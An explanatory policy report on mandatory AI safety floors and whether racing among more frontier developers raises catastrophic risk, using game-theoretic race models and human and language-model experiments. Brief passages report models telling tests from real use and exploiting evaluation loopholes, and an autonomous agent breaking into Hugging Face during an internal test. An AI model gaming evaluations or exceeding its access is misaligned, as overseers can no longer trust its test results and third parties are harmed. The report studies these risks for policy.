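# Mandatory Safety Floors and the Number of Competing AI Developers

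## What is a mandatory safety floor?

A mandatory safety floor is a legally enforceable minimum level of safety that every covered developer must meet. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term refers to minimums for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. These minimums are meant to prevent severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems escaping their developers' control. Many supporters of floors argue that companies racing one another will skimp on safety, and that a legal minimum would prevent this. If they are right, a country with a good floor has less reason to worry about how many companies compete.

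A floor can require testing, disclosure or security. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposes all three. A qualified third party would test large models for their level of risk in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Developers would report safety incidents promptly. They would also protect their model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a stolen model, and hire people to try to break in.

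Laws often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to decide which models count as large. A developer can calculate this number before anyone knows what the model can do. Some proposals add a financial test. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would apply to a developer only if its models are very large and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

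Few companies are that big. On 3 December 2026 US officials met the signatories of the Trump administration's AI accord, a set of safety pledges. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX (the owner of xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between them in 2026, as of 18 November. A stricter count might include only three companies. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) treats Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the big US labs, and also records a new flagship model from Alibaba in China that month.

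American politicians also use "floor" for a federal standard that states may exceed but not undercut. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's plan for "a federal floor" in this sense. Such a floor sets a minimum for state laws rather than for companies, as a safety floor does.

### Conduct, disclosure and enforcement

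A conduct floor sets what a developer must do or achieve, such as passing a test before release. A disclosure floor requires a developer to publish or report its safety practices but lets the developer decide how strict those practices are.

The document disclosed is usually a safety framework, a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and notes that most risk management remained voluntary. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its summary of its legislative proposal, points out that laws in California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a framework. A company can fully meet a pure disclosure floor by publishing a lax framework and following it.

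Starting with disclosure can still be reasonable. Amodei says that Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules, he argues, might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would provide evidence for better rules later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation, and he took the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, as his model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups likewise told the US Senate in a September letter that transparency will fall short without binding standards, and that government should write those standards.

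In practice the two kinds mix. In late 2025, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, a New York bill on frontier AI, defended a version that required large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. That version also barred them from releasing a model if their own tests showed that it would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This ban governs conduct, but its strictness depends on tests that the developer designs.

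A floor can also be law and change nothing. If a developer already tests each model for eight weeks, a statute that requires six won't change what it does. A statute that requires twelve may not either, if no official ever checks. An effective floor requires more than the developer would have done anyway, and somebody enforces it. The same floor may therefore be effective for a careless developer but not for a careful one.

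Several American proposals for mandatory testing have a weakness of the second sort. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework built around a compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could ship the model if the evaluation ran past its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would generally require developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deployment. But MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that this bill also permits deployment if the government misses its deadline. Under either rule, if the reviewer had too few staff to finish on time, developers would only have to wait for the deadline to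 pass.

The White House accord is not law, so it does not set a mandatory safety floor. Its signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA, and to hiring an external auditor by the end of 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding".

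### The claim that a floor neutralizes competition

Part of the case for regulation does not depend on competition. An externality is a cost of a firm's choice that falls on others, so the firm ignores it. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the developer may lose customers and face a lawsuit, but most of the harm falls on the patients. A monopolist would have this problem too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which unsafe choices put only the player's own position at risk. It lists as a limitation that many real safety failures harm other actors or society at large.

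Rivals add the racing effect, the fall in safety caused by each developer's fear of being beaten. Formal models suggest that this effect can grow as the industry splits among more developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, describes the effect in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*. In his example, Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes A's customers. Next time A also tests for three months, and the testing period keeps shrinking, to two months and then one.

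This decline in testing time stops at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both companies test for one month, either would be worse off returning to six months by itself, even if both would prefer that everyone test for six. A law that requires six months prevents both companies from testing for less time.

Neutralization is the claim that a floor reduces or eliminates the risk added by more competitors. People make this claim in three strengths, and evidence for one may not support another.

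The boldest version of the claim is that the number of firms stops mattering once there is a floor. Suppose that without a floor, two rivals would each test for three months and ten rivals would each test for one. A four-month floor makes every firm test for four months in both cases. Bores comes close to this version when he writes that minimum standards ensure that companies "do not face competitive pressure to cut corners". His evidence is New York's data security law, under which the state's attorney general has won lawsuits and settlements. These cases show that the state enforced its minimum, but showing that security stopped depending on the number of competitors would require comparing markets with few firms to markets with many.

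A more modest version of the claim is that a floor makes the number of firms matter less. If the floor in the same example is two months, it doesn't affect the two rivals, who already test for three months, while the ten must increase their testing from one month to two. The difference in testing time between the two-firm and ten-firm cases falls from two months to one.

The remaining version concerns coordination. Law can hold many rivals to a restraint that they could not maintain by voluntary agreement. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) identifies two defects of a voluntary code: it is only as good as its weakest link, and nobody enforces it. The Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry body, illustrates both. Every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to it, according to Lawfare, but it has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight.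 Competition over reputation does not reliably make slower companies follow, either. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* observes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. By September 2026, even OpenAI, which would have to obey the rules, was asking for them. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

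Coordination can also take the form of a common rule, which limits the speed of development for every developer at once. A safety floor, by contrast, lets developers move as fast as they like once they have met it. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of one common-rule scheme, ranging from pauses that rest on public pressure alone to a legal duty to run evaluations and pause when they reveal dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

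A single bill can contain both a conduct floor and a common rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a draft before Congress that would require models to meet standards set by the government. This requirement is a conduct floor. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within bounds, which is a common rule. If such a law worked, it would support the claim about coordination, but it would be hard to tell how much the floor contributed.

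### Level, slope and number of firms

People often confuse the claim that the floor made us safer with the claim that it made competition safe. The invented figures below give the chance of a serious accident in a year for industries of two, five and ten firms.

| Number of firms | No floor | Floor that lowers the level only | Floor that also weakens the link | Floor that removes the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
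| 2 | 10% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 24% | 20% | 10% | 6% |

With no floor, going from two firms to ten adds 14 percentage points of risk. The floor in the third column lowers every figure by four points, but going from two firms to ten still adds 14. A rule on the theft of model weights might have this effect, because it removes one source of danger that is about equally large however many developers compete, while developers still cut their testing as more rivals appear. Only the last two columns show neutralization, partial in one and complete in the other.

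A floor that halved every figure in the "no floor" column would give 5, 8 and 12%. Ten firms would still be 2.4 times as dangerous as two, but the difference between them would shrink from 14 percentage points to seven. The difference in points is a better measure here than the ratio because it reflects how many accidents the extra competitors cause.

A floor can also reduce the number of firms. Suppose that ten companies face the floor in the third column and five of them leave because they cannot afford to comply. Risk falls from 24% to 12%. Four of those twelve percentage points come from safer conduct, and the other eight come from the five companies leaving. Someone who saw only the totals might attribute the whole reduction to safer conduct.

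Critics suspect that this is sometimes the aim. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The standard response is to exempt developers below a certain size. Lehane would apply the duties only to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt startups, and says that a federal framework should not entrench incumbents. Such a threshold exempts small firms while they stay small, but a company that wants to reach the frontier must eventually cross it.

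### What the claim needs in order to hold

The number of firms stops mattering altogether only if five conditions all hold. The modest version of the claim can still be true if some of them are only partly met.

1. Safety can be measured. A legislature can set a minimum only for something that an inspector can observe. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could then pass every required test with a dangerous model.

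2. The minimum exceeds what firms would do anyway. Bores says of New York's data security rules that they "formalized what responsible companies already do". He means it as reassurance for business, but it implies that such rules change only the conduct of the less responsible.

3. Officials find breaches and punish them. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the rule has to be definite enough to break. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would allow fines of $2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. That comes to $730 million a year, more than the $500 million in annual revenue at which the bill begins to cover a system. The Institute for Security and Technology found a vaguer text in the framework that it studied, where several duties hang on the phrase "severe risk" and no definition follows.

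4. The floor covers all relevant firms. One uncovered rival that can win the race by skipping tests keeps the pressure on everybody else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but finds this difficult beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

5. Rivals cannot move the race to something that the floor leaves free. If the law governs only what a company sells, the company can race in what it builds and uses internally. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems offered to third parties. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As Broadband Breakfast points out, that breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would not have counted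 it as a covered incident. The SAFE AI Act would close part of this gap, since government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.

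## Why might more competitors mean less safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model from which much of the later research on AI races starts. It was first a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, being first is worth a great deal, precautions slow a team down, and no law sets a minimum level of safety.

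### A race with one winner

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Only the winner's precautions then affect the outcome. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

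A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team can see every other team's capability, and call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by taking fewer precautions. If it does so it wins, and can expect just under s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as

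s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is larger than e. This is the Nash equilibrium of the race.

If the leader has a capability of 0.4, the second team has 0.3, and there is full enmity between them, the leader's safety is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. Both teams give up almost all of their safety, but the leader would also win if both took every precaution, since 0.4 − 1 is still more than 0.3 − 1.

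The number of teams matters because it shrinks the lead. If n random numbers fall between 0 and μ, they divide that range into n + 1 gaps that are equally long on average. The lead is one of these gaps, so its average length is μ/(n + 1). When μ is smaller than e, the average risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

With e = 1 and μ = 0.5, the risk is about 0.83 for two teams, 0.92 for five and 0.95 for ten.

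A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would have nobody to beat and would lose everything in a disaster. Most of the risk therefore comes from adding a second team. Merging ten teams into five would lower the risk by about four percentage points, while merging the last two into one would lower it by 83 points. Taken literally, the model implies that whether there is a race at all matters much more than whether five or ten companies are in it.

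These percentages are not forecasts. Setting μ = 0.5 assumes that skipping precautions can help a team more than skill can. Even the most capable team possible gains only half a point from its skill, while a team that drops all its precautions gains a full point. The model also leaves out the externality that would tempt a monopolist to be careless, so all of its risk comes from racing.

### Skill, information and enmity

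The results change a lot if skill counts for more. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with full enmity (e = 1). The first column of results repeats the case above. In the other columns, μ is 2 and the teams' knowledge varies.

| Number of teams | μ = 0.5, all capabilities known | μ = 2, no team knows any capability | μ = 2, each team knows only its own | μ = 2, all capabilities known |
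|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 92% | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Raising μ, the importance of skill, from 0.5 to 2 lowers the risk between two teams that can see each other from 83% to 42%. In every version of the model, risk falls as μ rises, because a team gains less by cutting corners. Policy can do little to change μ, which depends mostly on the technology, but the paper suggests steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

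The race is safest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, the smaller of μ/(en) and 1. The n appears because a team's missing precautions matter only if it wins. With ten equal teams, each wins one time in ten, so each has less reason to be careful than it would against a single rival.

If each team knows only its own capability, more teams can make the race safer. In this version, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Adding teams reduces risk only when skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, the formula gives a risk that falls from 2.1% for two teams to 0.5% for five, then rises to 3.8% for ten.

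These results matter for disclosure floors. Rivals learn about a company's precautions from its safety framework, and they learn who is ahead if they also read its capability test results. A developer already has some idea of its own capability, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Letting teams see one another's capability can reduce the risk when enmity and μ are both low, but with full enmity it can only raise the risk or leave it unchanged.

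Enmity has a large effect. If five teams with μ = 0.5 halve their enmity from 1 to 0.5, their risk falls from 92% to 83%, the same drop as if three of the five had left. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study another method, a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half of its prize to causes that all the teams value as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves. So a country that can't or won't reduce the number of developers could still try to reduce what each loses by coming second.

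### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the Armstrong model, a new team arrives with its own capability and takes no resources from the others, but real laboratories compete for the same researchers, chips and investors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

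Suppose the industry's total resources, such as researchers and chips, stay the same but more firms share them. Each firm then puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it arrives. The added risk comes entirely from how the firms use those resources.

In the model, firms can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number they can expect to lose, but they race anyway. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI would earn the winner 20 unless it led to a catastrophe, in which case every firm would lose 50. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the winner can expect 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 50 = −8. Every firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, which is worth 0. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect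 −0.4 × 50 = −20, so it has reason to race. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda describes the reasoning of such firms: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, the mathematics that financial economists use to value the option to wait before investing. It identifies a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, which is a reason to doubt that companies will slow down by themselves once the danger is plain.

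Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors conclude that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A company that asks for rules binding on everyone, as OpenAI has, may therefore be sincere.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because firms can spend them on precautions as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of ordinary competition policy. The economists also see merit in a cautious public project, which would add a competitor but could still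 reduce risk, since private firms might respond by becoming more careful.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a calibrated model to estimate how much of the hurry comes from rivalry, rather than from impatience or from harm that firms ignore.

### Firms that wait for a rival's mistake

Competition can also make firms hold back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release an AI product now or later. Either product may be unsafe. A firm that waits can test its product privately, but the tests are imperfect. A firm that releases now gains a larger share of the market, and everyone then learns whether its product is safe. If it isn't, the firm can withdraw it. Because the two products are similar, evidence about the safety of one also helps firms judge the safety of the other.

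The economists compare the rivals' choices with those that would maximize their joint profit. They assume that an early release loses money on average, after counting the damages the firm may have to pay. If private tests are perfect, nobody learns anything extra from an early release, and the two firms together would do best to wait. As competitors, they may both release immediately in a race to the bottom, because each wants the larger market share. This race becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the two products become more alike. If one product is safe, a similar one probably is too, and each firm then expects to face a working competitor.

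Suppose that the products share all their flaws and private tests are poor. Each firm could then learn whether its own product is safe by watching the other's release. Each would rather its rival released first, so one or both may wait even when their joint profit would be highest if both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In the general case, the market moves from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry as the probability that the technology is unsafe rises. When that probability is high enough, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

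Two points limit how far this result contradicts the models above. First, "insufficient" here means too little to maximize the firms' joint profit. If an accident would do great harm to the public, society is usually better off when neither firm releases early. In that case, a firm that waits for its rival to go first doesn't harm the public. Second, the model has only two firms, so it compares competition with coordination, not two competitors with ten. With ten, waiting might become more tempting because another firm would be more likely to go first, but rushing might also become more tempting.

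The paper identifies a case in which coordination would be especially useful. Sometimes each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, but release if it expected the other to release. When both release, the economists call it a race driven by "fear of missing out". A law that convinced each firm that the other would wait could be enough to keep both from releasing, and neither would have a reason to resent it.

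The model also shows when a monopolist would release at the right time. A company's incentives match society's only if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, equals the benefit to consumers divided by its own profit. Suppose a company would pay for a tenth of the harm from an accident. The unpaid harm is then nine times what it pays, so consumers would have to gain nine times its profit. If they gain only twice its profit, the monopolist releases too early, even though it has no competitors.

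A leading firm may also slow down because it is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets beyond what safety research can handle. Safety research improves at a steady rate. The paper describes a pattern of behaviour in which the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. But the model also has an equilibrium in which both firms race, and this persists even when safety research improves almost as quickly as the firms can develop.

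### People playing the race

In these models firms calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put people in a similar position. The researchers recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, without seeing the other's choice, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

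Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The experiment compared three groups, in which a winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

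The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but after the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They chose it 64% of the time at 10%, a condition the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the other two. The researchers had also preregistered a prediction that people who took more risk in a separate gambling task would be more likely to choose Unsafe, but they were not.

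The finding in the paper's title comes from a later exploratory analysis. Its clearest pattern is in how players responded to their opponent's last move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. The researchers had registered a form of analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that form, the estimate is much smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

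The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the simple analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this result is also not statistically significant. The direction reverses only when the analysis lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. If both had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. This estimate is significant when the analysis also accounts for a player's first move (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same analysis links being further ahead to a higher chance of choosing Unsafe. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because choosing Unsafe is what puts a player ahead. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people copy a reckless rival, but only tentative evidence that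 the player who is behind takes greater risks.

### Language models playing the race

The human experiment always had two players, so it can't show what happens when more join. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and extended it to three, four and five players. Two of these researchers had also run the human experiment.

In the two-player game, the seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33%, and Google's Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. Two OpenAI models also played in larger groups, making 6,120 decisions across 180 races.

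| Number of players | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models took the most risks in groups of four and fewer in groups of five, which no simple explanation based on competition predicts. The increase in risk-taking from two players to three looks larger for GPT-5.4-nano, at 54% to 84%, but GPT-5-nano barely changed. Pham and colleagues ran no two-player condition matched to the larger races, and they don't claim to have measured an effect of group size.

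Comparisons between group sizes call for caution because the payoffs change along with the number of players. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 unit a round in a group of two, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 units in a group of five. A model that became more reckless in a larger group might be responding to the lower reward for safety or to the longer prompt, rather than to the extra rivals.

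It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a new round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding one or two players to a group of three never changed the overall rate of Unsafe choices by more than 11 points.

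### What the games leave out

The participants in the human experiment spent about 20 minutes on it, for a fixed £2 and a bonus of at most £5. Unlike companies, they couldn't talk to each other, merge, leave the race or ask for a rule. A company's decision to cut a month of testing also involves engineers, lawyers and investors who may disagree. The participants knew the exact odds of a setback, whereas no developer knows the odds that its next model will cause a catastrophe.

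The most important difference is that a setback in the experiments hurt only a winner who had taken risks, whereas a disaster in Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models also hurts the losers. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, this is why firms keep racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Neither experiment can test that argument, because players in both could avoid the danger by coming second.

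Neither shows whether ten companies would be more careless than two. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to groups of different sizes while keeping the rewards for safe and unsafe play the same.

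## What does an enforced minimum change in a race model?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model does not include a legal minimum, but adding one takes only a small change. The extension and its figures are original to this report.

### A floor under the Armstrong race

Suppose the law requires every team to choose a safety level of at least f, and inspectors enforce this perfectly. Suppose also that each team can see the others' capabilities, and that enmity is full (e = 1).

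Without a floor, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is equal to its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to set its own safety below s − Δ. If the law sets a floor of f, the second team can legally do that only when s − Δ is higher than f. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ + f and still win, or complete safety if Δ + f is more than 1.

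In the earlier example, where the leader was ahead by 0.1, a floor of 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster from 90% to 40%.

A floor can raise the safety level of a team that already exceeds it. Without a floor, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. A floor of 0.2 lets the leader raise that to 0.5, because the second team can no longer drop all its precautions. Similarly, if a developer tests for eight weeks and its closest rival tests for two, a law requiring six weeks might lead the developer to test for longer.

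As long as f + μ is no more than 1, where μ is the highest possible capability, the average risk of disaster with n teams is

1 − f − μ/(n + 1).

The floor and the number of teams appear in separate terms of the formula, so raising the floor lowers the risk by the same amount for two teams as for ten. Above that limit, some leaders reach complete safety and the formula becomes more complicated. The table gives the results for μ = 0.5.

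| Floor | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | Risk added by going from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% | 95% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 33% | 42% | 45% | 12 points |
| 0.7 | 14% | 22% | 25% | 11 points |
| 0.9 | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4 points |

A floor of 0.5 makes the race much safer, but eight extra teams still add 12 percentage points of risk, the same as without a floor. Extra rivals add less risk only when the floor is high enough for leaders with long leads to reach complete safety. Those leaders can't become any safer, so the longer leads that come with fewer rivals add little safety.

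No winner can legally be less safe than the floor f, so the risk can never exceed 1 − f. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, so adding any number of rivals can raise the risk by at most 1 − f. With a floor of 0.9, the most it can rise is 10 percentage points, and the harm from adding rivals disappears only as the floor approaches 1.

The effect also depends on the technology. If skill counts for more, with μ = 2, a floor of 0.5 cuts the risk from 42% to 11% for two teams and from 82% to 33% for ten. The gap between two teams and ten shrinks by about half, though the same floor can leave it unchanged in another race.

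Such a floor would be hard to write into law. In the model, f is a probability, so a floor of 0.9 guarantees that the winning project has at most a 10% chance of causing a disaster. A legislature can require a developer to run tests, but nobody can say how likely a disaster is once the developer has passed them. The calculation also assumes that obeying the law costs nothing, that no team leaves the race and that inspectors are reliable, though inspectors may not be reliable if they compete for the developers' business. Finally, teams in the model can get ahead only by cutting safety, while real companies can also put more of their resources into speed.

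### When companies race on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 preprint by the economist Li Gan, models a race in which labs choose how fast to develop AI. Each lab divides its own computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose its capability share.

The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts with the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. If labs spend half their computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of every lab.

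Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. It also means spending longer with dangerous systems, but in Gan's main scenario the extra learning matters more. Gan uses "the value of a month" for the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks in each month. A value of 1% means another month of delay lowers this sum by 0.01.

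Each lab has a hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger for which it would accept another month of delay. The further labs slow down, the less another month is worth, and they stop slowing when its value falls to their hurdle. If a common rule sets one speed for every lab, the hurdle is only r, the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits. Delay postpones those profits but doesn't change who wins. For one of N racing labs, the hurdle is

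Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term, Nr, reflects an externality. A lab that speeds up endangers the value of all N labs but considers only its own, so it will wait only if waiting brings N times as much safety. The second term comes from the contest for commercial leadership of the industry. This prize makes up a share π of the industry's total value, and κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning it.

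Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, π at one half and κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. With three labs, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. Their sum, about 8.3% a month, is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

Adding labs raises both terms. The table shows the results when the prize stays the same size relative to each lab's other value.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
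|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk and a fourth adds six. A fifth adds none, because with four labs, all of them already put everything into capability except the 5% reserved for safety. Each new lab brings its own computing power, unlike the firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model, but adding a third or fourth lab still increases risk.

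These figures assume that new labs change the incentive to hurry but not the total danger at a given speed. Gan also models the case where each new lab adds its own danger. Each lab may then slow down as others join, but in every case the total risk still rises from one lab to five.

Rivalry for the prize explains much of the hurry, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk with three labs falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common-rule result. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33% with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates will speed up for a much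 smaller advantage over its rivals.

### A safety floor that leaves speed free

Gan also requires all three labs to spend more of their computing power on safety. This works like a conduct floor, but it sets an exact share rather than a minimum.

| Required safety share | Spent on capability by racing labs | Risk with racing labs | Risk with a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
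| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, but the labs also race harder. With more safety research under way, a month of delay removes less danger, so labs reach their hurdle at a higher speed.

In another of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The White House accord would have the same limitation in this model, since it covers safety controls and leaves speed to each company.

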